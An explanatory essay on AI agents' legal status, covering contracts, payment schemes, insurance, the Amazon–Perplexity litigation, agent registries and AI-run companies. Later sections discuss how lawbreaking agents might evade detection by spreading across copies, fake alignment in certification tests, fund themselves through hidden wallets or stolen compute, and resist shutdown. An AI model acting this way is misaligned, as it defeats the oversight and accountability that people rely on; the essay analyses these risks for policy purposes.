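An AI agent cannot sign a lease, sue a supplier or open a bank account in its own name because it lacks legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It can use banks, contracts and courts only through its principal, the person or firm it acts for. When an agent buys timber for a registered furniture company, it pays from the company's account, and the company can sue if the timber never arrives. If the same agent works for an unregistered workshop, it can use only the owner's accounts and legal rights.

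An agent's access therefore depends mostly on whom it works for. Whether the agent obeys the law makes little difference now, because a bank or seller deals with the principal and usually knows nothing about how the agent behaves elsewhere.

### Contracts that agents make for their principals

American law has long allowed software to bind the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A person can also form a contract with a program, for instance by pressing a button they know will complete an order. A federal law from 2000 has a similar rule, provided the program's action is legally attributable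 to the person it would bind.

The drafters thought of these programs as tools and assumed that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. This assumption works well for a warehouse program that orders 500 boxes whenever stock falls below 100, because the owner chose both numbers. An agent told to keep a workshop supplied chooses the seller, the quantity and the price itself. Section 14 establishes that the agent's order can be a contract, but it doesn't settle whether the owner authorized that particular order. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and in their official comments they left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

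The act also protects people who act for themselves more than people who act through agents. Under section 10, someone who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a program can cancel if the program offered no chance to correct the error and the buyer acts promptly. The rule covers only errors made by an individual, so a buyer whose agent makes the same error with a seller's agent has to rely on the general law of mistake, which gives less protection.

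A company is also unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

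That decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. More capable agents raise harder cases. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who leaves market research, product design and a pitch to investors to a team of agents, with no human oversight. The agents might break a website's terms of service or mislead the investors. They might also need to buy data, license a patent or sue a seller who does not deliver. Kolt points out that it is difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for what autonomous agents do. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, but it normally requires the wrongdoer to be a person.

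### The case that current law is inadequate

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves commercial disputes, published *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* in April 2026. It summarizes a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. McCormack and Hoffman expect courts to settle disputes about agents with doctrines designed for people, and think the results will be costly, inconsistent and hard to predict. They also doubt that ordinary competition between companies will supply the missing rules.

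Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which introduces an interview with McCormack and Hoffman, lists several of the difficulties, including one about consent. Websites commonly show customers their terms and ask them to click a button to accept, and courts examine whether a reasonable person would have noticed the terms. It is unclear what counts as notice when software clicks the button.

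Another difficulty is ratification, the rule that someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized deal becomes bound by it. Suppose a workshop's agent orders $5,000 of oak instead of pine. If the owner learns of the error and uses the oak anyway, a court could hold the workshop to the whole contract. A company whose agents place thousands of orders a day may accept many mistaken deliveries before anyone checks them against the instructions, and a court would then have to decide how much the company knew.

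Software can also repeat one error many times. If a fault adds $2 to each of 3 million purchases, no customer will sue over $2, but together they have lost $6 million. A class action would let them sue as a group, so a small fault could lead to a very large lawsuit. McCormack and Hoffman expect new litigation of this kind, and disputes over what an agent agreed to.

The association's own answer is the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for attaching legal terms to agents' deals. According to Trinsic's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, an agreement between two agents typically lacks verifiable terms, a clear jurisdiction and an identified way to settle disputes. The protocol is meant to supply all three. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports that it would work alongside several existing payment schemes.

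The association earns its revenue from arbitration and helped create the protocol, so it has an interest in finding the courts inadequate. Hoffman is more cautious about the remedy. He observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, and it remains open whether that will be enough for agents. The difficulties over consent and proof make contracts with agents uncertain rather than void. A company can reduce much of the uncertainty by agreeing in advance with its regular suppliers on what its agents may order.

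### How agents pay

A seller who receives an order from software cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's program using a stolen card. Card networks and technology companies have therefore built schemes that identify the agent, record what its user authorized, or do both.

| Scheme | Check on identity | Check on authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A digital signature shows that Visa has approved the agent | The signature is valid for one merchant and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying |
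| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard registers and verifies the agent | A substitute card number works only for that agent, within the cardholder's consent |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Companies rely largely on lists of agents they trust | The user signs a digital record of the purchase, or of limits set beforehand |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The merchant checks that the order comes from a known AI platform | A payment token works for one seller, up to a set amount and time |
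| x402, begun by the crypto exchange Coinbase | None required | The owner of a digital wallet, or software holding its key, signs the payment |

Google's scheme shows how a record of authorization can help in a dispute. Suppose a user signs an instruction to buy running shoes for no more than $120. The seller can use it to show that a $110 pair was within the limits, and the user can use it to show that a pair of $300 boots was not. The record is less helpful when the instruction is vague. An agent told to buy "a nice present" for up to $300 could choose the boots, and the signed limits would not settle whether the user had to accept them.

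A scheme called x402 works more like a coin-operated machine. A website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends a signed payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The website checks that the payment is valid, then delivers the data or service. This suits purchases worth a fraction of a cent, where a typical card fee of about 30 cents would far exceed the price. Some companies that process these payments screen the wallets, but the scheme itself does not require anyone to know who owns them.

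Payment methods also differ in whether a mistake can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge and may get the money back from the merchant, while a stablecoin payment is normally final. Even with a card, it may be unclear whether an agent's purchase was unauthorized. Under US debit card rules, a customer who gives someone else the card is generally responsible for what that person spends until the customer tells the bank to stop it. The rules refer to a person, so a court would have to decide how they apply when a customer gives card details to an agent.

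None of these schemes, as described, checks whether an agent obeys the law in the rest of its work. Visa or Mastercard could remove a misbehaving agent from its list, which would at least make good conduct valuable. But an agent that commits undetected fraud elsewhere can present the same valid signature as an honest one.

Public figures on the use of AI agents measure traffic better than trade. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in the journal *AI Frontiers*, cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic. The report found that more than half of that traffic was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700 percent. An agent can make hundreds of requests on one shopping trip without buying anything, so sales may have grown much less.

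Surveys have the same weakness because they record intentions. In a 2025 Boston Consulting Group survey, also cited by Hadfield and colleagues, 81 percent of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping, and 42 percent would let it do all the shopping in at least one product category. Actual purchases started very low. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions, while its network handles hundreds of millions of payments a day.

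### Credit and insurance

An agent cannot owe money, so a bank that finances its purchases is lending to the principal. If an agent charges $2,000 to a company's credit card, the bank has assessed the company's income and credit record, and the company has to repay the bank. A careful agent might help its principal build a better credit record, but the agent does not get a credit history of its own.

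Lending programs on public blockchains come closest to an exception. They lend to any digital wallet that deposits enough collateral, so software that controls a wallet can borrow without giving a name. The collateral must be worth more than the loan. An agent might deposit $1,500 of one digital currency to borrow $1,000 of another, and the program sells the deposit if its value falls too far. Such a loan can be convenient for an agent that already has assets, but it does little for one that needs starting capital.

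Insurance likewise covers the businesses that build or use agents. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has for years sold policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses caused by faulty AI tools, including chatbots. Other insurers have moved toward excluding AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business's ordinary liability policy may therefore not cover what its agent does.

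Insurers could charge lower premiums for lawful agents. Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 claim in 1 percent of years if its developer has trained it to refuse unlawful orders, and in 4 percent of years otherwise. To cover expected claims, an insurer would need to charge $1,000 a year for the safer agent and $4,000 for the other. To set these prices, it needs to know which kind of agent it is insuring and how often each kind causes losses. Loss records for agents are still short, and a new model may behave differently from the one the insurer has data on.

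### Amazon's attempt to exclude Perplexity's agent

A seller may refuse to deal with an AI agent even if the agent has a willing principal and a valid card. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on sites such as Amazon. Once the customer says what to find, the assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon, which launched its own AI agents that year, had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow such products in its store.

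The central dispute was over identification. A browser usually sends each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that describes the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal its assistant, which made the assistant harder for Amazon to block. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, and a similar California law, citing security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep out customers' agents because they do not look at advertisements.

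In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon's site while Amazon's lawsuit continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, under the ruling, an agent might break the law by entering a customer's account against the site owner's wishes, even with the customer's permission. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

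In August the appeals court overturned the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. Amazon sent its pages to the customer's computer first, so Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed it.

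This reasoning resembles the idea behind the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, that the user acts through the software. It also leaves open what happens if an agent enters a system its user never meant it to enter. By the court's logic, the user would have accessed the system, but the law punishes only intentional access, so possibly nobody would be liable under it.

The court decided who had accessed the store but did not order Amazon to allow agents, and Amazon has continued to resist them. In September the appeals court rejected another Amazon request to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon claimed that Perplexity's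 own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court.

The lawsuit is still going on. In November, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the amended complaint. The judge thought at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's servers directly in some cases, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity in those cases.

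The dispute shows that an agent can lose business by identifying itself honestly. If half of online shops refused any agent that identified itself, an honest agent could compare prices at only the other half, while a disguised one could use them all. Identification helps an agent only where sellers treat identified agents better than unidentified ones, and many sellers cannot yet tell which identified agents are reliable.

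### Registration as a condition of doing business

Registration might let sellers be more selective. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that people and companies need an official identity to use much of the legal system. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Today a firm generally has to register with a state to sue in its courts, and a credit rating agency needs to know which firm it is rating. AI agents have no comparable system of official identity.

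Hadfield and Koh discuss letting an agent make contracts only if its owner has registered it to an identified person or company that is accountable for everything it does. A cheated seller would then have someone to sue. But courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal who gives an agent a broad goal may be unable to predict how the agent will pursue it. Hadfield and Koh therefore think new liability rules will probably be necessary as well.

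In August 2026, Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies to design a more detailed system. Hadfield and colleagues compare its main element to a license plate. A third-party registry links each agent to its principal and gives the agent a pseudonymous identifier. A seller can see that the agent has an identifier without learning the principal's name. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can ask the registry to trace the agent to its principal.

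The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the AI model behind it, the tests the model has undergone, who the principal is, and what the agent may do. A seller could ignore the profile, check only that the agent has an identifier, or ask for particular details. The identifier might be enough for a small purchase, while a bank could require proof of authority before a large transfer. The designers believe companies could begin with existing technical standards and would not need a new law.

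Letting sellers choose how much to check lowers the cost of verification. If a registry query cost 2 cents, the fee would be negligible on a $500 flight, but an agent that buys web pages for a tenth of a cent each would pay 20 times the price of each page to verify the purchase. Registries would also have to track agents that copy themselves, merge or exist for a fraction of a second.

Privacy is a harder objection, because a registry that records every agent's activity could reveal what the agents' principals buy, read and plan. The workshop proposes leaving the most sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. People may still lose some anonymity if websites start asking them to prove that they are not agents.

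Protecting privacy can also weaken reputation. The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in computer security usually means that each company sees a different number for the same user. If so, two sellers cheated by the same agent could not discover this by comparing records, and a boycott like the one by five suppliers in the earlier example would be impossible. The registry could warn sellers, but it would have to decide which complaints to believe.

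Hadfield and Koh ask how long a bad record should last. A permanent ban could punish an agent for one accident, but if owners can erase records, a dishonest agent can start again. An agent's developer may also replace the underlying model, and it is unclear whether the new version deserves the old one's reputation, good or bad.

### Rewards for registering

Registration provides useful information only if enough owners take part. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes to attract them by offering more legal protection in return for more disclosure.

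| Tier | What the owner does | What this provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Registers the agent under a unique identifier | The legal system can identify the agent |
| Standard | Gives the agent a defined legal status | The owner receives legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive |
| Full | Also posts a surety bond and adopts a contract for settling disputes | Injured parties have money to claim and a way to claim it |

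A surety bond guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes a loss. Werbach hopes registration will also give insurers the information they need. Cheaper insurance would then attract more owners to register, which would give insurers better information, without the government having to force anyone to join.

Many small firms declined free registration when it also exposed them to tax, so voluntary registration of AI agents may attract few owners who expect it to increase their liability. Limited liability is a strong incentive to register because it caps what an owner can lose. But the owners who value it most may be those with the most dangerous agents. A surety company would have to examine these owners carefully, or it would face the same problem as a bank whose high interest rate attracts risky borrowers.

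### Companies run by AI

Legal personhood, modeled on the corporation, would go further than registration. Hadfield and Koh mention it as another way to make agents accountable. An agent could be sued in its own name, but it would need assets that a court could seize. Otherwise a seller who won a judgment against it would collect nothing.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, develop this idea into the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People own it and must disclose their ownership, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An owner might put $10,000 into an A-corp and let its agents trade with it, without giving them access to the rest of the owner's savings.

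Every act of an A-corp requires a secure digital certificate. The AI manager that holds the main key can issue more limited permissions, such as one that lets another agent spend up to $100 but not borrow. A bank or seller checks that the permission covers the transaction and does not need to know how many copies of the agent are involved. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp cannot disown an act by claiming that the agent went beyond its job, because every act under the A-corp's certificate is legally its own.

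Arbel and colleagues argue that identifying the human owner isn't enough, because owners often cannot watch or control what agents do. They say the law should also give the agents a reason to behave well. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and it loses them if the A-corp has to pay damages. So the manager would have a reason to share its keys only with agents that have the same goals and will not waste the A-corp's assets.

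This depends on agents responding to losses much as a rational company would. Arbel and colleagues claim only that agents pursue goals and can take consequences into account, not that they are conscious. But an agent that expects to finish its task before any lawsuit ends may give little weight to the A-corp's later losses. Hadfield and Koh warn more generally that economists do not yet know enough about AI systems to assume that these systems behave like the agents in economic models.

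Company law already allows something close to an A-corp. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that software can control an ordinary limited liability company through its private agreements. In Delaware, the directors of a corporation must be human, but a limited liability company need not name its owners in its formation documents. An agent may therefore be able to do business through such a company while outsiders have trouble finding the person behind it. The A-corp would make this arrangement official and remove the secrecy.

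Argentina and Delaware have considered similar legislation. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a law to give AI agents legal personhood through companies of this kind, and the Argentine Congress was still considering it in late August 2026, according to Hadfield and colleagues. In July, Delaware introduced a proposal for a new legal entity, the "Artificial Intelligence Company", which was also still a proposal in late August. Delaware's decision matters because most large American companies are incorporated there. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood.

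### Who would pay for the harm

The most serious objection to these companies is that owners could use them to avoid paying for harm. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which an owner normally loses no more than the money put into the A-corp. Suppose an agent has a plan that would earn $3,000 but has a 5 percent chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5,000, which is more than the plan would earn, so an owner who had to pay for all of it would reject the plan. If the A-corp holds only $10,000, the owner's expected loss is $500, so the owner could still expect to profit from the plan.

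| Money available to pay for damage | Owner's expected payment | Owner's expected gain | Expected damage left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |

The plan stops being profitable once more than $60,000 is at stake, even though that amount would not fully compensate the victims. Werbach's surety bond could therefore correct much of the incentive that limited liability creates, but only if the bond is large enough for the risk. A very large bond would keep out owners with little money.

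Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability has exceptions. Owners remain responsible for their own wrongdoing, and courts sometimes let creditors pursue the owners of a company that never had enough money for its business. They add that making an owner pay deters nothing if the owner could not have prevented the harm. This is a fair answer for genuine accidents, but an owner who cannot control an agent can still decide whether to use it, how much money to give it and how much insurance to buy. Full liability would influence all these choices. Arbel and colleagues accept that experience might justify making owners pay more.

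Hadfield and colleagues are unsure that AI agents need legal personhood. They observe that the existing law of accidents, property and companies can hold people accountable without giving rights to AI. This argument is most convincing when an agent has a known principal that can afford to pay, such as Air Canada. It fails when nobody can find the principal or the principal has no money. Registration makes principals easier to find, and bonds or insurance help ensure there is money to pay claims. Legislators could require both without making the agent a legal person.

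## Whether AI agents that break the law would lose that access

An agent that uses its principal's bank account and legal rights can lose them only if the principal does, unless it has no lawful principal. Researchers have measured some of what firms lose when they are excluded, but most of what follows about agents is argument, supported by a few experiments and one real break-in.

A law-following agent refuses actions that break the law, even when its principal orders them. An unconstrained agent breaks the law whenever doing so serves its goal. The law binds people and companies, so an agent cannot yet commit a crime. Kolt notes that recent laws in California and New York refer instead to conduct, such as theft or extortion, that would be a crime if a human had committed it. This is also the most practical definition of lawbreaking by an agent.

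### Agents with and without a lawful principal

An AI agent with no lawful principal, such as a stolen copy of a model or an agent whose owner operates under false names, resembles an illegal business. It cannot open an account at a bank that checks its customers' identity, and it cannot ask a court to make anyone pay. These limits apply from the start, before anyone has caught the agent doing anything.

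An agent that breaks rules for a registered furniture company is more like a firm that hires off the books. The company keeps its bank account and can still sue its customers. It loses them only if someone detects the violation, traces it to the company and then refuses to deal with the company. Let G be what the company gains from the violation, d the chance of detection, t the chance that investigators then trace it to the company, and V the value of the business it would lose. The threat of exclusion deters the company only if

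d·t·V > G.

Suppose the agent can earn the company an extra $20,000 by ignoring the license terms on some data. If d is 10 percent, t is 50 percent and V, the amount the company would lose, is $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 and the violation does not pay. If banks and customers would react mildly and V is $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000 and the violation pays. The company may also blame the agent and replace it. If customers accept that, V is little more than the cost of changing software.

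*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives legal reasons to expect weak deterrence. Lawless behavior will be hard to detect as agents get better at deception, and it may be hard to prove that a particular agent caused the harm. A company can also arrange to have few assets to pay a judgment, and legal immunities protect governments from many lawsuits.

Replacing employees with AI agents may also remove a check on the company. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, notes that agency law assumes that agents, such as employees, have their own duty to obey the law. A clerk whose employer tells him to forge customs forms may refuse or report the request because he could go to prison. An unconstrained AI agent has no such fear. Its records could replace the clerk's testimony as evidence, but only if someone keeps them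 and investigators can read them.

### What carries over from informal firms

The table compares the parts of the productivity gap. The column on firms is based on measurements and models of real businesses, while the other two are based on analogy.

| Part of the gap | Informal firms | Agent with no lawful principal | Agent that breaks rules for a registered principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Less able owners tend to stay unregistered | Legal status does not change ability, but the best models may be out of reach | No obvious effect |
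| Credit | Firms lack capital, though registering alone brings few loans | Ordinary lenders refuse, but the agent may need little capital | Uses the principal's credit until caught |
| Courts | Matter little to the smallest firms | Limited to deals that need no lawsuit | Uses the principal's rights until caught |
| Hiding | Probably holds back mostly mid-sized firms | Copies can spread out and stay small | No human accomplices to inform |
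| Savings from evasion | Can exceed what the owner loses | Avoids nearly all compliance costs | Avoids the cost of the rules it breaks |

Differences in ability could explain much of the gap between formal and informal firms, but they need not exist between legal and illegal agents. An exact copy of a company's agent, running without permission, would be as able as the original. If the original added $50 of value an hour and the copy added only $30, the whole $20 difference would be the penalty for operating outside the law. Comparing agents might therefore measure that penalty more cleanly than comparing firms does.

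Selection could return if lawbreakers have to use weaker models. Their agents would then be less capable on average, for reasons that have little to do with banks or courts. A developer that keeps its strongest model on its own computers can close a customer's account, but anyone can run a publicly released model. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of one such model, from OpenAI, with most of the safeguards removed by users.

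### How much credit an agent needs

Computing power is to an agent roughly what tools and wages are to a workshop. Arbel and colleagues call it a hard constraint. An agent stops running without computing power, and with more of it, the agent can run more copies, reason for longer and store more information.

But an agent can rent computing power by the hour, so it may need very little money to start. Suppose an agent spends $100 on computing power and reinvests everything it makes. With a return of 50 percent a week, it would have more than $10,000 after 12 weeks, but with a return of 5 percent, it would need 95 weeks. These returns would fall as the agent ran out of customers. A competitor that could borrow $10,000 would have that much from the start. Exclusion from credit is therefore a serious handicap in a business with thin margins but a minor one in a very profitable business, as Reuter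 argued about gambling and heroin.

Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy of an AI agent that escapes its owner's control would be "unbanked". A seller of computing power would prefer a customer backed by a registered company, because the seller could enforce a contract with that company. This is plausible for a large purchase on credit. A seller paid in advance has much less reason to care, unless the law requires it to check who its customers are.

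*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a way for agents without assets to borrow. A public ledger would record whether an agent had finished past tasks well and on time. The agent would pledge the resulting reputation score as collateral, and the score would fall if it defaulted.

A lender cannot sell a damaged reputation, so it still recovers nothing from a default. But borrowers who fear losing their reputations may default less often, which would lower interest rates just as good records do. Lenders would have to keep loans small, because an agent whose reputation will bring it $500 of future profit gains by defaulting on a $1,000 loan. A new agent could borrow nothing because it has no reputation to lose.

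### When strangers would deal without recourse

Many deals give neither side much to sue about. A buyer that can test data before paying doesn't need a court, and neither does a seller that is paid first. Lacking a court becomes a problem when one side has to do its part before the other, or when a defect appears only later.

Xu suggests that smart contracts, programs that hold and release money automatically, could replace courts in such cases. For example, one agent might hire another to run a calculation and deposit the payment with the program. The second agent submits a mathematical proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and pays. Neither agent has to trust the other or know who owns it.

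This works for a calculation because a program can check the result. But someone has to judge whether timber is dry or a market forecast is competent, and both sides have to trust that person. Deposits also tie up capital, so being unable to sue or be sued makes a shortage of capital worse. An agent with $1,000 that must leave its whole payment on deposit for 30 days can buy only about $12,000 of supplies a year. A registered competitor might get the same supplies on credit and pay after its own customers have paid.

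Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept that gossip and reputation can settle disputes in a small community whose members deal with each other repeatedly. But they expect trade by advanced AI systems to be widespread, complex and mostly between strangers, and therefore to need formal law. The Vietnamese manufacturers gave customers credit without usable courts, which suggests that private enforcement can support firms of moderate size. However, these manufacturers knew where their customers were, and the customers could not return under a new identity.

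### Hiding a system that can be copied

Hiding keeps some firms small, but an agent may be able to grow without any single part of it becoming large. In the earlier illustration of Ulyssea's model, hiding L workers multiplies their wage bill by 1 + L²/160. Hiding 40 workers in one workshop would therefore cost the wages of 440 workers, while hiding them in ten workshops of four would cost the wages of 44. A firm can seldom split up like this because each workshop needs a capable manager, whereas an agent can make copies of a capable manager.

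Copies of an AI system that share a goal may also have no reason to inform on each other in return for leniency. Reuter thought the danger of such informing kept illegal businesses small. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems an unrestricted right to copy themselves, partly because many copies could coordinate against people. They would also deny AI systems broad privacy rights, which could let the systems develop dangerous abilities unseen.

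Hiding a group of copies is still risky. Identical agents tend to behave alike, so an investigator who understands one violation may recognize the rest. Even if each violation has an independent 1 percent chance of detection, there is a 63 percent chance that someone will detect at least one of 100. Copies that work together also have to communicate, and investigators may find the messages.

Copies of an AI agent may not cooperate with each other. Arbel and colleagues distinguish an agent that wants a task done from one that wants to do the task itself. Copies can share money safely if they only want the task done, but if each wants to do it itself, they are rivals for the money.

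The hardware may be easier to find than the agents. Advanced AI runs on specialized chips, which O'Keefe and colleagues note usually sit in large data centers and come from a small number of suppliers. They discuss chips that would run only agents certified as law-following. Such chips would make hiding much harder, but they are a proposal, and existing chips would not have the restriction.

### Why obeying the law might pay

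An unconstrained agent can do everything a law-following agent can, and can also break the law. A law-following agent therefore has an advantage only if others can recognize it and give it better terms. Suppose a supplier would give 30 days' credit to any agent it knew would never commit fraud. If the supplier cannot tell which agents those are, it has to offer every agent the same terms, and the law-following agent gives up the profits of fraud without getting better terms in return.

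O'Keefe and colleagues propose ways to show which AI agents obey the law and give those agents an advantage. Developers could disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. A digital identity could show that an agent had passed a test of whether it obeys the law, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that had not passed.

The law could also let a human cancel an unfavorable contract that an unconstrained agent had persuaded them to make. For example, such an agent might sell timber for later delivery at $100 a ton, when the market price is equally likely to rise to $120 or fall to $80. If the contract is binding, the seller loses $20 a ton when the price rises and gains $20 when it falls, compared with selling at the market price. If the buyer can cancel, the seller still loses $20 when the price rises but gains nothing when it falls. The seller then loses $10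 a ton on average, which is a good reason to use an agent whose contracts are binding.

These measures would create an advantage that the market might not provide. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require law-following agents in high-stakes uses, above all in government, rather than relying on customers to reward them. They are unsure how far to regulate private companies. In a later report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call such agents only a "plausibly desirable" technology.

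Certification also depends on agents behaving the same way in use as in tests. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models appeared to share their developers' goals during testing while concealing different ones. An agent that could do this might get the certificate and its benefits without obeying the law.

Hadfield and colleagues offer a simpler reason why legal status might benefit a business run by agents: companies may be reluctant to deal with it if they cannot sue it for breach of contract. This is a prediction, though it fits evidence from Eastern Europe that managers who trusted the courts gave new customers more credit.

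But a seller mainly cares that the agent keeps its promises to the seller. An agent can pay every bill on time and still evade taxes or sell stolen data. Xu's reputation scores would record finished tasks and good work, so a reliable dealer in stolen data could score well, just as honest drug sellers earned good ratings on Silk Road. Hadfield and colleagues therefore describe an advantage for agents that others can sue, whether or not those agents obey the law in the rest of their work.

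A partner's lawbreaking puts a seller at risk when the authorities may seize the partner's assets. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism. Anyone who had lent to an imprisoned merchant could not recover the money, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. A lender might avoid an unconstrained AI agent for the same reason, but only if seizures were common enough to worry about.

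Salib and Goldstein mainly worry about a different danger, violent conflict between people and AI systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under current law, companies own such systems and may shut them down or reprogram them. A system with its own goals would expect this, so a further penalty for breaking the law would hardly deter it. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, v = 0 for a system with no future trade to lose, so any gain from cheating is enough to make it break the promise.

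They would therefore give these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A system that expected many profitable trades would have something to lose by attacking its trading partners. The argument rests on game theory, and its empirical support comes from human affairs. For example, one review of research found that about twice as many studies linked trade between countries with peace as found the opposite.

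Even in their model, the two sides may still fight, because each will attack if it expects the other to. Trade also requires people to have something to sell. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, since her half hour is worth $500. An AI system that was short of chips might hire people for the same reason, because people do not need chips to live. If it was short of energy, it would compete with people for something they do need, and seizing the energy could be worth more to it than any trade. In that case, its right to make contracts with humans would be worth very little.

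### Why breaking the law might pay more

Obeying the law costs a law-following agent money, because it has to find the relevant rules, keep up with changes and decide what to do when the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obeying every law may be too burdensome, and that it is often hard to predict how a court would rule.

Suppose a law-following agent considers 1,000 deals a year, each worth $100. It refuses 50 that look doubtful, although only 10 would break the law. It earns $95,000, while a competitor that ignores the law and accepts every deal earns $100,000. To catch up, the law-following agent would have to earn about 5 percent more on each remaining deal, through cheaper credit or better customers. Because 40 of the refused deals were lawful, a better understanding of the law could recover $4,000 of the $5,000 it lost.

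Some harmful behavior may also be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when one person does it may be damaging when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to establish for software. An unconstrained agent could therefore profit from harming people without clearly breaking a law.

Shutting agents out of banks could have the same drawback as strict enforcement against informal firms. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an excluded agent may turn to cryptocurrency, work in the informal economy and store its earnings in hidden digital wallets, with little oversight. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency, or at least unregulated currencies, unless a person has authorized it.

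An agent would gain little from a hidden wallet if it could not buy what it needs. Xu describes a possible market in which owners of computer chips sell computing time through a blockchain and agents pay for it from their own wallets. An agent that earned enough could then keep itself running without a bank or a human sponsor. Xu presents this as a design for giving agents economic independence and does not establish that such a market would be large, cheap or reliable.

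An agent can also steal what it needs, which doesn't require credit or the victim's agreement. Stolen money is still harder to spend without access to banks, as drug money is. But an agent doesn't need to launder stolen computing power or information that it can use directly.

Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to want proof of who is behind an agent, but give four reasons why this demand will not be enough. People injured by an agent they never dealt with had no chance to check it. Agents can deceive careless customers with false credentials. Some customers, such as buyers of illegal goods, prefer anonymity, and others would rather not know who is behind the agent.

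A business can profit by choosing not to find out whether the AI agents it deals with are dishonest. Suppose a website can check each agent for $1. If one agent in 50 would cheat the website out of $100, a reliable check saves it an average of $2 per agent, more than the check costs. If the agents cheat other people instead, the check saves the website nothing. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses to check agents' credentials, and would hold any business that failed to do so jointly liable for the harm.

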